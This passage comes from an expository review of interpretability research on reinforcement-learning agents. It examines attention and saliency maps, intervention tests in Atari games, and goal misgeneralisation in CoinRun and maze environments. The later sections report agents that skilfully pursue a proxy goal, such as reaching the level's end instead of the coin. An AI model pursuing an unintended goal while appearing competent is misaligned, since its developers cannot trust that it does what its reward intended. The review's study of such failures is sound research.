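The fish entered from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The researchers pasted it into the image without adding it to the game engine, so the agent could see the fish but not destroy it. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was still there, so the agent turned back and fired again.

The second shot is the best evidence that the agent was responding to the fish. An agent with a memorised routine for the start of an episode might happen to turn left and fire once, but it would be less likely to come back and fire again.

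Mott and colleagues wanted to show that what the agent attends to influences its actions, not just that the two occur together. With an ordinary network, inserting a fish into the game could not show this, because the fish might change the attention and the action separately. In this agent, all information about the fish has to go through the weighted sums, so if the fish changed the action, it did so through them.

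However, the evidence is a single illustrated sequence, and the researchers report no response rate. One success in one trial rules out only rates below 5% (at 95% confidence), and only if they did not pick their best example. They also don't report how often the agent turns and fires at that point when there is no fish. Since the game consists largely of turning and firing, the agent might have done so anyway.

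The test also had no lure. A plain rectangle of the same size and colour as the inserted enemy would have shown whether the agent fires at anything that comes in from the side. Seaquest's divers are a natural lure, because the player should pick them up instead of shooting them.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer called this part of the paper "extremely convincing" and described the fish as a known object at an unexpected time and location. The agent had met many fish before, so the test doesn't show how it would react to an unfamiliar enemy.

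It is also unclear how well this agent played. The paper lists two Seaquest scores for agents of this design, 546.5% and 28.2%, on a scale where 100% is human level, but does not say whether either belongs to the agent tested with the fish. A simpler agent whose queries never changed scored 1,435.9%. The researchers attribute this to the enemies' regular pattern, which leaves little need for decisions that build on earlier ones.

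### Checking the attention maps

If 500 of the 540 locations had a weight of 0.001 each, together they would supply half of an answer while looking dark on the map. To check whether such small weights mattered, Mott and colleagues set every weight below 10% of the map's largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one again. They ran the agent 15 times with the cut-off and 15 times without it in each of four games.

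| Game | Score with the cut-off, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They concluded that the cut-off did not degrade the agent's play, and the results are consistent with that, but the margins are wide. If the margins are standard errors, weighting the four games by their precision gives an average of 93% ± 7%, which is also compatible with a loss of about a fifth. The agent evidently gets most of the information it needs from the bright areas, though it may get a little from the dark ones.

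This check identifies the locations that the agent uses, but not what information they hold. Going by the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, neighbouring locations are 8 pixels apart, but each draws on a patch of the current image about 36 pixels across. The last layer before the attention step also has its own memory, through which information can spread by one location per step. After ten steps, a bright spot on the map could reflect something 80 pixels away, half the width of the screen. An agent could therefore attend to the fish but use information about something else, or learn about the fish by attending to another spot. Similar mixing contributes to the dispute over attention weights in language models.

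Overlapping patches can also make the maps hard to read. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) examined visualisations of Mott and colleagues' agent and found that the attention was often shifted off the objects. In Space Invaders, one query's attention to the enemies appeared above and to the left of them, and another's appeared below and to the left. In Boxing, they could hardly connect the attention to the game, although the agent scored 743.6% on the human scale. Their own agent computes attention over patches that do not overlap, and they report clear maps in all 57 Atari games they tried. They judged both agents' maps by eye, so measuring the shift would be a useful next step.

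### Trip wires that the agents set for themselves

In several games, Mott and colleagues saw what they call "trip-wires", spots that an agent watches for a crossing object. In Space Invaders, two trip-wires moved with the player's ship, one on each side. When a bullet crossed one, the agent moved the other way.

Breakout had a trip wire with two stages. The agent's attention was first spread around the ball, then narrowed to a spot on the ball's path. Once the ball passed that spot, the agent moved the paddle towards it. In the racing game Enduro, one query attended to the road just in front of the player's car. Each match is the sum of a content part and a position part, and the position part was larger here, so this was mostly a "where" query.

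These descriptions come from watching the agents play. The agent has to dodge bullets and meet the ball anyway, so it would often move after something crossed the watched spot even if the spot had no effect on its moves.

A tester could find out by planting objects in and around the watched spot. Mott and colleagues did not propose or run such a test, but it follows naturally from their account. In Space Invaders, the tester could paste a bullet into the image inside the spot, and in other trials paste it outside the spot but equally far from the ship. A harmless mark of the same size would serve as the lure. If the agent dodges because a bullet has crossed the trip wire, it should respond as follows:

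| Planted object | Inside the watched spot | Outside the watched spot |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | Dodges | Does not dodge |
| Harmless mark | Does not dodge | Does not dodge |

An agent that dodges the harmless mark inside the spot is responding to any change there. If an agent dodges bullets both inside and outside the spot, it has some other way of detecting them, perhaps a "what" query that finds bullets anywhere.

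The size of the patches makes "just outside" hard to define. A bullet 10 pixels from the centre of the spot is still inside the patch that the central location receives input from, and the network's memory can bring in information from further away over the following steps. The tester should place bullets at many distances and record how the response changes, including in the first step after each bullet appears.

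### An extra pellet and an upside-down formation

Other agents have ignored what testers planted. Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, changed scenes in two Atari games to see whether their agent had memorised its training. This agent has attention weights too, but they apply to a set of learned keys instead of places in the image. For each action there are 20 keys, and each key stands for a fixed amount of future reward between −25 and 25. The network condenses the screen into 256 numbers, compares these with the keys, and uses a softmax to get the weights:

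expected reward for an action = Σ weight × amount of reward, summed over the action's 20 keys

If nearly all the weight is on one key, the agent is confident about the reward it will get. The weights don't show where on the screen it is looking.

Annasamy and Sycara converted the keys back into images. For Ms. Pac-Man, the images contained yellow blobs in many places, which differed between actions. This suggested that the agent had memorised positions of Pac-Man and a move for each.

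The researchers then added a pellet next to a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat it but repeated the moves it had made in training, and its attention weights showed great confidence in those moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of aliens by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent shot from the far left again and failed to clear them.

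Another test used an impossible scene made by overlaying several training frames of Ms. Pac-Man. The agent had chosen a different action in each of four frames, and in the combined scene its weights strongly favoured all four. This fits the idea that the keys respond to Pac-Man's position separately from everything else on the board.

The extra pellet alone would be weak evidence of memorisation, because one pellet is worth little and an agent that noticed it might still have had a good reason to go elsewhere. The upside-down formation is more convincing because the agent still used its old strategy even though it failed.

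Annasamy and Sycara also tried to measure memorisation more directly. They chose actions by comparing the screen with the images made from the keys, and counted how often these matched the agent's actions. The best agreement was about 31%, compared with 11% for random choices. They write that 80–90% would have suggested that the agent was memorising arrangements of objects, and that imperfect images may explain some of the shortfall.

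Their results are compatible with the fish experiment. They designed their scenes by hand after studying what the agent had learned, so they were looking for failures, while Mott and colleagues presented a success. Neither group reported how often its agent responded. The agents' training also differed. The agent that ignored the pellet had seen 10 million frames, while Mott and colleagues trained the agents in one of their comparisons for two billion steps.

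### Comparison with human gaze

Attending to the same things as a skilled person may be a sign that an agent has learned what matters in the game. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues trained five agents per game for each of several attention-agent designs. They compared the agents' attention maps with *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a collection of eye-tracking recordings from people playing Atari games. Across five games and three measures of agreement, no design was clearly the best.

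Some of the designs' average scores are below chance, although Nikulin and colleagues write that all the designs did better than chance. On one measure of how closely an agent's attention matches a person's, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their main design scored 0.453 in Seaquest and a variant with sharper maps scored 0.693. But the main design earned more points in the game, averaging 2,440 against the variant's 1,368. Evidently, one agent can play better than another while attending to the screen less like a person, at least by this measure.

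They also noticed that when a target only a few pixels wide appeared at the left edge in Seaquest, the main design's attention increased there, and the agent then turned and shot the target. But it completely ignored targets near the top of the screen. A tester who inserted a fish at only one height could therefore get a clear response or none, depending on the height.

Whether the object is familiar may matter even more. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' blur-based saliency maps with a model of human gaze, using frames from late game stages that the agents had never reached. Agreement did not fall in Seaquest, where the late stages have more and faster enemies but no new kinds, but it fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. In one frame, the gaze model highlighted an enemy that the agents had never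 met, while the agents' map highlighted a familiar ladder. The researchers suggest that new objects caused the drop, but they did not insert or remove any to confirm this.

Guo and colleagues also looked at frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' maps agreed with human gaze more closely in these frames than in ordinary play. In one such frame, the map highlighted both Pac-Man and a ghost, much as the gaze model did, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

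## The displayed score in Amidar and the tunnel in Breakout

Researchers who explain an agent's behaviour with a saliency map rarely test the explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited work on saliency or attention maps for agents. Eleven of those papers made a total of 46 claims that used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and only three of the claims had any further experimental support. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the state of the game.

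### The 46 claims

All 46 claims equate the bright areas of a map with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Two of the three tested claims are Annasamy and Sycara's, about the extra pellet and the upside-down aliens. The third came from Rupprecht and colleagues, who suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The survey also lists six claims by Mott and colleagues, including those about the trip wires in Space Invaders and Breakout, but leaves out their experiment with the fish. It marks all six as untested.

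Atrey and colleagues object that some of these claims can't be proved wrong. One paper reported that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it, and it is unclear what observation could disprove a "misunderstanding". But a tester could check part of the claim by inserting divers, fish and plain shapes of the same size and counting the shots at each.

To make such claims testable, they propose a template:

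{concept} is salient → the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

A well-known explanation of how an agent plays Breakout has three parts: the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. Each part needs its own evidence. A saliency map gives evidence only about the first, and the tester has to observe the behaviour separately. What the agent has learned is hidden inside the network, so the tester has to infer it by changing the game and checking whether the other two parts still hold.

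### Three kinds of intervention

A game program keeps a record of where everything is, called the game state, and draws the picture from it. Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by whether they change the picture, the game state, and the concept the tester is asking about.

| Intervention | Picture | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise that a person would not notice |
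| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| "Fat-hand" | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods use distortions, which can show the agent pictures that the game would never draw. A semantics-preserving change avoids this and keeps the concept intact.

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causal models and describes an intervention meant to change one thing that also changes others that matter. For example, moving the player closer to a pellet also changes the player's distance from every enemy. Mott and colleagues' fish fits none of the three rows because they added this enemy to the picture but not to the game state.

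### Toybox

Atrey and colleagues made their changes in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that contains Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Tosch, Clary and colleagues describe it in a 2019 paper of the same name. A tester can pause a game at any point, export and edit its state, and resume play, which the standard Atari emulator for research did not allow. An earlier paper, *ToyBox* (2018), proposed using the games for acceptance testing, or checking a finished agent before anyone relies on it.

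The games are imitations, because the original source code is not available. To check them, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both the originals and the imitations. In Breakout and Amidar, the agents' scores and rankings were similar in the two versions.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel to the top of the screen, where the ball can bounce around and destroy many bricks quickly. Researchers have often described agents as digging these tunnels on purpose. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, wrote that their agent entered and left a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

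Atrey and colleagues began with a Breakout frame in which the saliency map highlighted a tunnel. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. Neither mirrored frame had the same saliency pattern around the tunnel. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell as the tunnel moved left and rose as it moved right. They concluded that the tunnel alone did not explain the saliency, which depended heavily on location.

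The frame with everything mirrored is the best evidence because only the side of the screen changes. Moving only the bricks also changes how far the tunnel is from the ball, and even a player who understood tunnels might pay less attention to a distant one. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the result counts against its having learned to aim at tunnels in general.

Atrey and colleagues compared only the maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball. Tosch and colleagues had tested the agent's behaviour by taking each brick in turn, removing the rest of its column so that only this brick blocked a tunnel, and recording how long the agent took to hit it. They expected an agent that builds tunnels to show some symmetry, for example between left and right. Instead, the agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly. It took longer to clear the column to the left of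 that one and some bricks in the upper left. The remaining bricks took longer still, all about the same time. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. When they watched the agent play, it hit the ball to predictable places regardless of the bricks.

The two results are consistent, although they come from different agents trained with different algorithms. Nikulin and colleagues similarly speculated that one of their Breakout agents had no concept of digging a tunnel and just kept striking wherever it had already broken through.

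### Scrambling the score

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player.

They suggest two explanations. The agent may have learned that a rising score goes with reward, which would be harmless. Or it may use the score to choose its moves. Amidar plays out the same way if the player makes the same moves, so the agent could use the score to track how far it has got through a memorised route. In that case the score is a spurious feature. Zahavy and colleagues had raised a similar worry about Breakout in 2016 and suggested training an agent that could not see the score, but left this for future work.

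Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

| Manipulation | Displayed score |
|---|---|
| Reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Stays at one number between 0 and 200 |
| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step |

They averaged the results over 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of each game. Their main measure was object saliency, which is how much the agent's estimate of future reward changes when an object is covered with the background colour.

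All four manipulations reduced or otherwise changed the total reward to varying degrees, usually because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues single out the reset and random scores, which jumped around, as the ones that made the agent play worse. However, the saliency of the score stayed very close to its normal course under all four manipulations.

The scrambled score contains no information about where the enemies are or which passages remain, so an agent that plays by watching the board should play as it did before. This agent played differently, which supports the conclusion that the display affects how it plays.

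The map of the normal game highlighted the right object, but it fit the harmless explanation equally well. Mott and colleagues had given an explanation of this kind for their own agent's attention to the score. The maps of the altered games were more misleading, because someone who saw only those would have thought the manipulations made little difference, when some were killing the agent.

It is less clear that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. A fixed score gives no information about progress, so it should have hurt such an agent at least as much as a score that resets. If the jumping scores did the most harm, sudden changes on the screen may have disrupted the agent instead.

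The agent in the score test may also have been sensitive to almost any change. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe an Amidar agent that regularly finished most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even though a board without enemies is easier. They compare the agent to an actor who knows only the script. Their agent learned with a different algorithm, so it may have been more brittle than the one in the score test.

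Atrey and colleagues did not report a control that would settle this, such as scrambling a patch of the same size in an empty part of the screen. The fixed and decremented scores are a partial control, because they are also wrong for the situation, but the fixed score doesn't change and the decremented score changes steadily.

### How closely saliency followed reward

Atrey and colleagues also calculated how far the reward and the score's saliency departed from their normal values at each step, and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.041 for the fixed score, 0.119 for the decremented score, 0.142 for the random score and 0.274 for the reset score. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is only 7.5% (0.274²) even for the reset score. Blur-based maps gave correlations between −0.10 and −0.02, and a gradient-based method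 gave 0.26 to 0.29.

The paper's main text describes the correlations for object saliency as statistically insignificant for all but one manipulation. The table in its appendix shows the reverse, with only the fixed score's correlation insignificant (p = 0.20). Even so, the significant correlations are weak support for the maps, because with about 1,000 steps even a small correlation can be significant, and the steps of a game are not independent. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled deaths. After the agent died, they set the saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value, so an early death lowered both relative to the normal game.

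A low correlation is not decisive evidence against the maps either, because they concern only the network's immediate output, while the reward depends on hundreds of actions, any of which could be fatal. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the input features. They explain the agent's decisions but not its performance when applied to a policy, and only the prediction when applied to a value function. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore explains behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. A fairer test of the Amidar maps would compare the score's saliency with how often changing the score changes the agent's action.

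### The enemies in Amidar

The third case began with an impression that enemies were more salient when close to the player. This suggested the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them.

Atrey and colleagues first measured five enemies' distance from the player and object saliency over 1,000 frames, and found no consistent pattern. One enemy was somewhat more salient when it was close (a correlation of −0.275), and another was slightly more salient when it was far away (0.119). When they then moved the enemies closer to the player or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, so distance had almost no effect on saliency.

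For the blur-based maps, the main text reports only that there was no correlation. In the ordinary frames, however, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations fell to between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. So the original impression had some basis, at least for these maps, but distance was probably not the main cause. Something that varied with distance, such as the enemy's position on the board, may have been responsible.

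None of this shows whether the agent avoids enemies. Tosch and colleagues tested that by changing how the enemies moved. In the normal game, enemies appear to follow fixed loops. Moving one has no lasting effect because it jumps back to the next place on its route. The researchers therefore replaced the loops with other rules, including one that made enemies turn at random and another that made them chase the player when it was in view.

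At first the agent did surprisingly well when the enemies started close by, because it was using up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies unharmed. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops. Tosch and colleagues suggest the agent had memorised the enemies' paths more than it had learned to avoid enemies.

### Exploratory or explanatory

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools. Researchers can use them to find hypotheses, but need other evidence before believing any. This seems right for the cases they studied. They noticed the score by looking at the Amidar map, but needed the manipulations to find out that it affected the agent's play.

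The evidence is narrow. The researchers tested two games and one training algorithm, A2C, and measured behaviour in only one of the three cases. They describe their choice of agent as arbitrary, and *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that Atari results depend on which random seeds researchers select and report. The algorithm can matter too. When Druce and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole and then tested them from a wider range of starting positions, one algorithm's agents succeeded in 92% of tests and another's in 82%.

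Atrey and colleagues also tested only feed-forward agents, which have no memory beyond their current input. They expect their method to work poorly for repeated interventions on agents with memory, since earlier interventions could affect later responses. The agents in the Greydanus and Mott papers had memory, so the results may not apply to them.

### Attempts to improve the maps

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defend saliency maps as a debugging tool. One of their agents scored well, at over 3,000 points, even though its network contained programming errors. Maps of the part that estimates the value of the current situation looked strong but chaotic, which led the researchers to two mistakes in how they had connected the network's layers. They could confirm these mistakes in the code, so the case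 is good evidence that maps can reveal problems that don't show in the reward. It is also an exploratory use of the kind Atrey and colleagues recommend. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* goes further and tries to make saliency more systematic by tracking it through training.

Other researchers have changed the formula. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that older maps highlight anything that changes the agent's estimates, even if it has nothing to do with the chosen action. Their method, SARFA, uses a softmax to convert the expected reward of each action into a share of the total. It then combines two quantities:

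Δp = the chosen action's share before the change − its share after the change

K = 1 ÷ (1 + the change in the relative shares of the other actions)

saliency = 2 × K × Δp ÷ (K + Δp)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, gives the change in the other actions' shares. The saliency is high only if the change to the input reduces the preference for the chosen action and leaves the other actions' standing relative to each other mostly unchanged.

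In the earlier example, an agent gave three actions the scores 2, 1 and 0, which we treat here as expected rewards. The blur that raised all three scores by one had a saliency of 1.5 under Greydanus and colleagues' formula, but its saliency under SARFA is zero because Δp is zero. The blur over the ball, which changed the scores to 1, 2 and 0, gives Δp = 0.42 and K = 0.94, for a SARFA saliency of 0.58.

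Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players puzzles to solve. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps of a chess program's move, 57% without a map, and 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method. Like the survey of students, this test measures how useful the maps are to people, not how accurate they are.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) looked for a measure of accuracy that did not depend on people's judgement. They criticise Atrey and colleagues for forming and checking their hypotheses by inspecting maps by hand, which is not quite fair because the score test measured reward and saliency numerically. Huber and colleagues compared five methods on four Atari games.

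In one check, researchers replaced the learned weights in a network's last layer with random ones. A saliency map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot when this happens, but maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little. Changing the method's formula to count only the chosen action largely fixed this.

They also ran the test that restores a covered image in order of saliency, where a higher score means the agent returns to preferring its original action sooner. For Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 when the covering was black, against 0.06 for a random map. When the covering was random noise, it scored −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22. Using noise to make SARFA's maps raised its score with the noise covering to 1.12, but its results with the black covering then fell to about the level of a random map. A map therefore seems to show how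 sensitive an agent is to one kind of disturbance.

Huber and colleagues also found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the displayed score, while every other method regularly did. They give much the same explanation as Mott and colleagues, that the score helps an agent estimate future reward. This might also explain why the score in Amidar stayed salient whatever number it showed, since object saliency measures changes in expected reward. But the Amidar agent played worse when the score jumped around. Running SARFA on that agent would show whether the method highlights a score that affects the agent's actions.

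## The moved coin in CoinRun

Atrey and colleagues came across the Amidar score while looking at a saliency map. In CoinRun, the spurious feature is part of the game's design, so researchers could test it by moving one object.

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives the only reward, 10 points. A program generates each new level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. But in the standard game the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level therefore earn the same reward in every training level, just as following the lamp's colour and following its position did for the door agent.

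### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. To find how often such an agent would fail, the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. They graph the failure rates without giving numbers, but report that the real agents failed somewhat less often than this baseline. The coin may have attracted the agents a little, or its odd position may have got more of them killed or stuck, which would also lower the failure rate because the researchers counted a failure only when an agent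 missed the coin and reached the end.

They also trained agents on sets of levels where the coin was sometimes moved. Moving it in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), describes the same experiments, and one commenter there read the graph as showing that failures dropped to about a third. The commenter also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins rose, so the extra variety seems to have made them somewhat less skilled.

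With 2% of coins moved, the training reward finally has a term for the missing situation:

average reward = 0.98 × (reward with the coin at the end) + 0.02 × (reward with the coin elsewhere)

An agent that finishes every level but always misses a moved coin still averages 9.8 points out of 10. A gap of only 0.2 points was enough to change what most agents did.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward defined. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. In their conference slides, they also use CoinRun to illustrate a capability failure, by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

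The reward in CoinRun was correct, since an agent received it only for collecting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the moved coin to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing. It adds that one system can have both problems.

To say "appears to pursue a goal" precisely, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the route τ that a policy takes. One treats the policy as an agent with some unknown goal R, and the other as a "device" that follows some fixed rule d without a goal:

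p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ given R) × prior probability of R, summed over the possible goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ given d) × prior probability of d, summed over the possible rules

A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agent is higher than p_device. The researchers tested this definition on four kinds of route across a 20 × 20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

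| Route | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows goal misgeneralisation. The gap of 15.9 means the agent explanation makes this route about eight million times more probable than the device explanation does. The third row shows a capability failure.

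The measure sorts these cases correctly, but the researchers wrote the routes themselves as clear examples rather than taking them from a trained network. They also say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the claim that the agent is capable and pursues a goal is based on watching it and counting what it does. A tester should therefore report separately how often the agent loses its skill and how often it skilfully does the wrong thing, because a single score for coins collected would combine the two.

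### Cheese, gems and keys

The researchers repeated the test in mazes. In one version, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere inside a region in that corner, enlarging the region from one agent to the next. The agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving only a few coins had made a big difference. This may be because those coins could lie anywhere in the level, while cheese inside a small region is never far from the corner, so an agent loses little by heading there first.

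Another version tested colour against shape. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The margin of error is about 6 points either way. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that the agent often could not see the red line.

In the last version, which has no misleading colour or position, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

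Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this because keys appear more often than rewards. A commenter on the forum post proposed a different rule, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". Both rules fit the agent's usual behaviour. A tester could tell them apart by letting the agent collect every key and then adding a new key and a chest at equal distances from it.

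### The policy and the value function learned different things

The CoinRun agents have an "actor" (the policy) and a "critic" (the value function). The critic's estimates help train the actor, but the actor does not use them when it plays, so the two can come to rely on different features.

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin had no significant effect on the estimate at any stage.

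They also made saliency maps from the gradient of the critic's output, and these highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers often found it hard to make sense of whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate, so they looked only at how strongly the map highlighted it. They conclude that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, but that the coin may still matter somewhat. The comparison of average estimates is better evidence because it varies the coin itself.

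The maps cover only the critic. The evidence about the policy comes from a behavioural test, although one commenter summarised the work as showing that the policy, too, paid much more attention to the wall than to the coin. The researchers made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could run through it. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. By the formula for clean trials, its chance of stopping is below 2.6% (at 95% confidence).

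The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. So although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right. Someone with only the critic's saliency maps would have correctly ruled out the coin as the main influence, but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### An agent that seemed to value the coin

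In 2020, another research team published a detailed study of a CoinRun agent, along with the agent and the tools for inspecting it. The agent had trained for about two billion steps. It received one 64 × 64 image at a time and had no memory. Since the coin was the only reward, the agent's value function estimated the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

The agent's skill depended heavily on training with varied levels. Two agents trained on a fixed set of 100 levels finished 62% and 64% of new levels, while agents trained on 100,000 levels finished over 99%. But the levels varied only in their layout, so training on more of them would make an agent better at running and jumping without teaching it anything about a coin in the middle of a level.

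The team used a method called integrated gradients on a layer of the network that recognises objects. The layer describes each part of the image with 32 numbers, its activations. The method imagines all of them growing together from zero to their actual size, and records how steeply the value function responds along the way:

attribution = activation × average slope of the value function for that activation

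The attributions add up to the difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate with every activation set to zero. The team grouped them into features, such as "coin" or "buzzsaw", and coloured the image accordingly. In ordinary levels the coin received positive attribution, which looks like evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

jbkjr and Langosco put the published agent into their own levels with moved coins. It ignored the coin and ran to the end, like theirs. This result counts for more than extra trials with the same agent would, because a different team had trained this one, with a different network and for ten times as many steps.

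The coin can receive credit from an agent that ignores it partly because the attribution concerns the value function, while the policy decides where to run. But the 2020 team also describes a problem with the attributions themselves, using an invented example. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The coin and the wall appear together in training, so both versions give the same estimate. Finding out how much the network adds for each requires an image that contains only one of them.

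jbkjr and Langosco used the team's tools on such images. With the coin moved, it generally no longer received positive attribution. In ordinary levels a single feature had responded to coins, but now several did, each mixed with something else, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. They call these results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that the network's way of detecting a coin depends on what is around it.

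The developer of the tools replied that the behaviour was not in doubt but that the attribution evidence had weaknesses. The agent had learned on an older version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed as grey squares in the top left corner. The new levels lacked these squares, so more had changed than the coin's position. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the altered levels both to choose the most important features and to measure their attribution, so a coin feature could have dropped off the list but kept some influence. If its attribution fell, either the network detected moved coins less well or it gave them less weight, and the maps can't show which.

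### A hidden buzzsaw and a false coin

The 2020 team used their tools mainly to explain why their agent sometimes died. They said it failed on about 1 level in 200, but in a test of 10,000 levels, the rates for the separate causes add up to 0.73%, or about 1 in 137.

In one failure, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it could use only the current image, which no longer showed the buzzsaw. The agent drifted too far to the right, and when the enemy moved on and the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it.

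This explanation fits the network's design, but the team chose the example by hand and notes that an unlucky random choice of action often contributes to such deaths. A tester could replay the jump many times from the same moment, with and without the enemy in front of the buzzsaw, and compare the death rates.

The team also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. At one such moment, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The attribution pointed to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network seems to have mistaken for a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Both are naturally occurring examples of a lure that changes the value function's estimate but not the agent's behaviour, since neither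 error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

### Editing the network

People may still misinterpret what a feature does from such maps, so the team checked their interpretation by removing features from the network and predicting how the agent would then die.

If v is the list of 32 numbers that stands for "buzzsaw", the edit subtracts from the activations whatever part of them lies along v:

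new activations = activations − v × (activations · v) ÷ (v · v)

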